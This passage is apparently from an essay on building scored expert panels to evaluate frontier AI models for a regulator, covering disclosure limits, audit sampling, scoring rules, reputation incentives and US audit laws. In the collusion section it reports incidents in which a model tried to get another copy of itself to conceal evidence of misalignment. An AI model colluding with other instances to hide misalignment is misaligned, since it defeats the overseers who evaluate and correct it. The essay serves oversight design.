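Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some test results secret, but secrecy also gives them power over what evaluators can publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. It warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

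Anthropic has since agreed to looser terms. According to Reuters, the company can't veto METR's findings about risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Redactions are less of a problem for a scored panel than for a public report, because an expert can give the regulator a probability without publishing the log it is based on, and the judge can read the log on secure premises.

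A more serious problem is that the experts never see some of the evidence. OpenAI's assessors have no access to its internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors from Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an engineer who alone knows about a failed test would still find it hard to tell them discreetly.

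Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The regulator could adopt the same rule and give the judge a list of every request the company refused. The regulator would also need a confidential channel for engineers, because experts can't ask for a test result if they don't know the test took place.

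### Auditing two claims out of twenty

The experts submit their reports before seeing each other's. To score the reports, the regulator needs to know which claims are true. If an outside team needs $50,000 to settle one claim, settling all 20 costs $1 million.

The regulator can instead wait until it has all the reports, then draw two claims at random and settle only those, for $100,000. If it settled every claim, it would pay each expert $1,000 per claim, minus $1,000 times the Brier loss. With the random draw, it pays ten times as much for each of the two drawn claims and nothing for the others. Each claim has a one-in-ten chance of being drawn, so the expected payment for any report stays the same. Honesty is therefore still the best strategy for a risk-neutral expert (one who cares only about the expected payment).

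The table shows the effect on an expert who believes each claim independently has an 80% chance of being true. The last row is for a risk-averse expert who values the total fee by its square root, so four times the money is worth only twice as much to them.

| | Settle all 20 claims | Settle 2 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of settling the claims | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected payment for honest reports | $16,800 | $16,800 |
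| Standard deviation of the payment | $1,073 | $3,394 |
| Probability that the risk-averse expert reports | 0.80 | 0.77 |

When only two claims are settled, one surprising result costs an expert $6,000, so cautious experts move their reported probabilities towards 0.5 to reduce the possible loss. Over 20 settled claims, good and bad luck largely cancel out.

The regulator can remove this incentive by paying with lottery tickets. For each settled claim, the expert wins $10,000 with a probability of 1 minus the Brier loss. Since the expert can only win or not win, anyone who prefers more money to less wants the best chance of winning, which comes from reporting honestly. Zhang and colleagues, who use the same method in peer prediction, trace it to a 2005 proposal for risk-averse experts. However, the lottery raises the standard deviation of the payment to $5,185. A single lottery for the whole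 $20,000 would raise it to $7,332, which is why Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing the questions into groups and holding a lottery for each.

Limited liability causes a different distortion. The payments above are never negative, but suppose the regulator can afford a fee of only $5,000 per settled claim and keeps the penalty at $10,000 times the Brier loss. If the penalty is larger than the fee, the regulator can withhold the fee but can't collect the rest. An expert who gives a claim a probability of 0.8 then expects $3,680 for reporting 0.8 and $4,000 for reporting 1. If the regulator could collect the full penalty, the figures would be $3,400 and $3,000, so the honest report would earn more. To prevent this exaggeration, the fee must be at least as large as the largest possible penalty. The regulator may be able to afford that here, but not when the penalty has to outweigh the value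 of an expert's shares in the company.

Random audits give experts a reason to be honest, but they are a poor way to catch wrong answers. If one of the 20 claims is wrong, two random audits will miss it 90% of the time. The regulator can audit a crucial claim more often without spoiling the incentive, as long as it reduces the multiplier on that claim's score to match. For example, if it audits a claim half the time, it should double the claim's score.

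Some claims can't be settled however much the regulator spends, such as whether the 20 test systems are typical of real power grids. Peer prediction helps little with these claims, because its guarantee for experts with different priors requires thousands of participants and the panel has four. The regulator can do little more than pay the experts a flat fee for their answers and ask for detailed reasons.

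### Side deals and shared errors

Two experts can exploit a rule that pays one of them for correcting the other. Suppose the first receives a flat fee, the second earns $1,000 per point of improvement under the logarithmic rule, and both believe the probability is 0.8. If the first honestly reports 0.8, the second has nothing to correct. If the first reports 0.1 instead, the second can expect to earn $1,363 by changing it to 0.8, and they can split the money.

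A market scoring rule removes the profit from this deal because it also scores the first expert, whose expected payment falls by the same $1,363. Scoring each expert separately against the audited claims also removes the profit, because one expert's report then doesn't affect the other's payment. Neither rule prevents a deal between an expert and the company under review, which would gain from the verdict itself.

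AI systems might collude without payment. METR reports that OpenAI disclosed incidents to it in which a model tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. The regulator therefore shouldn't fill both AI places with copies of one model, and it should keep the systems from exchanging messages until their reports are final.

Systems from different developers can make the same mistakes because they were trained on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had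 different designs. The models in that study are older than those a regulator would use now, but the finding suggests that choosing the two best systems won't provide two independent opinions.

The next table shows how much this matters when the judge initially considers a claim equally likely to be true or false. Each AI system is right 80% of the time, and both say the claim is true.

| When one system is wrong, the other is also wrong | Chance that the claim is true |
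|---|---|
| 20% of the time (independent errors) | 94% |
| 50% of the time | 88% |
| Always (identical systems) | 80% |

The judge can't tell from the reports which row applies. The regulator can estimate this beforehand by asking both systems to assess a few hundred claims from past cyber tests with settled but unpublished results, and counting how often both get the same claim wrong. Human evaluators can't assess hundreds of test claims, so the regulator should ask them to list their sources, then check whether they relied on the same ones.

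### Reputation, rankings and trust

The two human evaluators may care more about their reputations than about an expected fee of $16,800. An evaluator who calls a model safe will be blamed if it later shuts down a hospital, but one who wrongly calls it dangerous may never be found out, because the regulator blocks the release. That encourages false alarms. Evaluators also need access to the company's next model, which encourages false reassurance, and the two pressures are unlikely to cancel out exactly.

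Publishing each evaluator's accuracy would make their reputation depend on being right, but a meaningful record takes a long time to build. Detecting an exaggeration of 10 percentage points takes about 600 results by the bound quoted earlier for AI systems, or 300 reviews with two audited claims each. The regulator could instead publish only the panel's overall probabilities and keep individual reports confidential so that companies can't punish a particular evaluator, but then the public couldn't see each evaluator's record.

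A public ranking would also discourage the four experts from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen describe this effect among forecasters competing for prizes for relative accuracy. Nine of the ten leading forecasters on the platform Metaculus had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One of the ten told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time after realising it was better for them not to share. The judge needs the experts' explanations, so the regulator should pay each expert by their own score and avoid ranking them.

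Experts also have some reason to distrust a scoring rule they can't check. Sempere and Lawsen proved that the rule then used by Good Judgment Open, a major forecasting platform, wasn't proper. In some cases, forecasters could improve their expected score by entering a probability much higher than the one they believed. The regulator should publish its rule and have an independent statistician verify it.

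Understanding the rule doesn't guarantee honest reports either. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a lottery rule like the one above. Participants who were told about the incentives reported less truthfully and tended to err towards the middle of the scale. Practice rounds on settled claims may work better than a formula, because experts can see how shading their reports lowers their scores.

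### Harm that nobody could collect on

The regulator may also want to know how likely the release is to cause a catastrophe. If it blocks the release, it can never score that forecast. If it allows the release, the answer may take years, and by then forecasters may no longer care about their scores. Sempere and Lawsen describe a highly ranked forecaster who faced a question that could take five years to resolve. The forecaster expected many points if the answer was yes, and wrote that they probably wouldn't care about their score by the time the question could resolve to no.

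To elicit estimates of extinction risk, the regulator could try paying experts in advance. An expert would receive $1,000 now and repay an agreed amount in ten years if humanity survives. The largest repayment the expert accepts would then reveal their estimate of the risk. Ignoring interest, an expert who thinks the chance of extinction is 20% should agree to repay up to $1,250, while one who thinks it is 1% should agree to repay up to about $1,010.

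Bank loans undermine this scheme, because nobody would repay them after extinction either. If both experts can borrow and save at 5% a year, each will accept any repayment up to $1,629, the amount they would owe a bank for the same $1,000. The regulator then can't infer their beliefs from whether they accept the offer. It is better off paying only for the 20 claims about what the model can do. It can still ask the experts how much harm they expect, but it should treat the answers as unpaid opinions.

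### The judge's verdict

After the experts submit their first reports, they can read each other's reasons and revise their reports. The judge should see both versions, because experts can settle on a shared mistake. The regulator can also have the judge state a probability for each claim before the draw and score those probabilities in the same way. This gives the judge a reason to check an argument instead of accepting it.

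If the experts still disagree, the judge needs to find out whether their priors are the cause. The judge can ask each expert how many times more likely the test results would be if the model were above the line than if it were below. If they give the same answer, they agree about the evidence and differ only in their priors. The regulator then has to choose a prior itself and should publish it, because that prior could determine whether the company may release the model.

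### Where a panel could sit

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 already have some of the access a panel would need. Anthropic started giving METR employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce's project will last six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

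None of these programmes appears to score its evaluators' forecasts. OpenAI's published protocols cover topics such as scope, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication. Scoring would be simplest to add at Apollo Research, whose *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments that verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Its OpenAI project will examine four such claims, including whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. Before the work starts, Apollo's staff and OpenAI's could each submit a sealed probability that each claim is true, and an outside body could score the forecasts for claims that later investigation settles.

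Illinois has gone further and become the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the audits don't begin until 2028. According to the technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a redacted report must appear within 30 days. However, the audit checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, so an auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised without giving a probability that the model is dangerous.

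California regulates the auditors but doesn't require audits. The state is due to open its auditor registry in 2027, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out audits the law covers. Their reports must include results, limitations and a signed statement of compliance, but Mondaq's list of requirements doesn't include scored forecasts. The state will also award a voluntary credential to auditors who demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks, and it has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria. These could include a record of scored forecasts on settled claims.

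The only federal measure is the White House accord of September 2026. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes it as a voluntary pledge under which companies use external auditors and oversee themselves. The developer hires the auditor under both the accord and the Illinois law. In the panel described here, the regulator would have to write the claims, hold the money and draw the claims to be audited. Otherwise, the company under review could choose claims it already knew it would pass.
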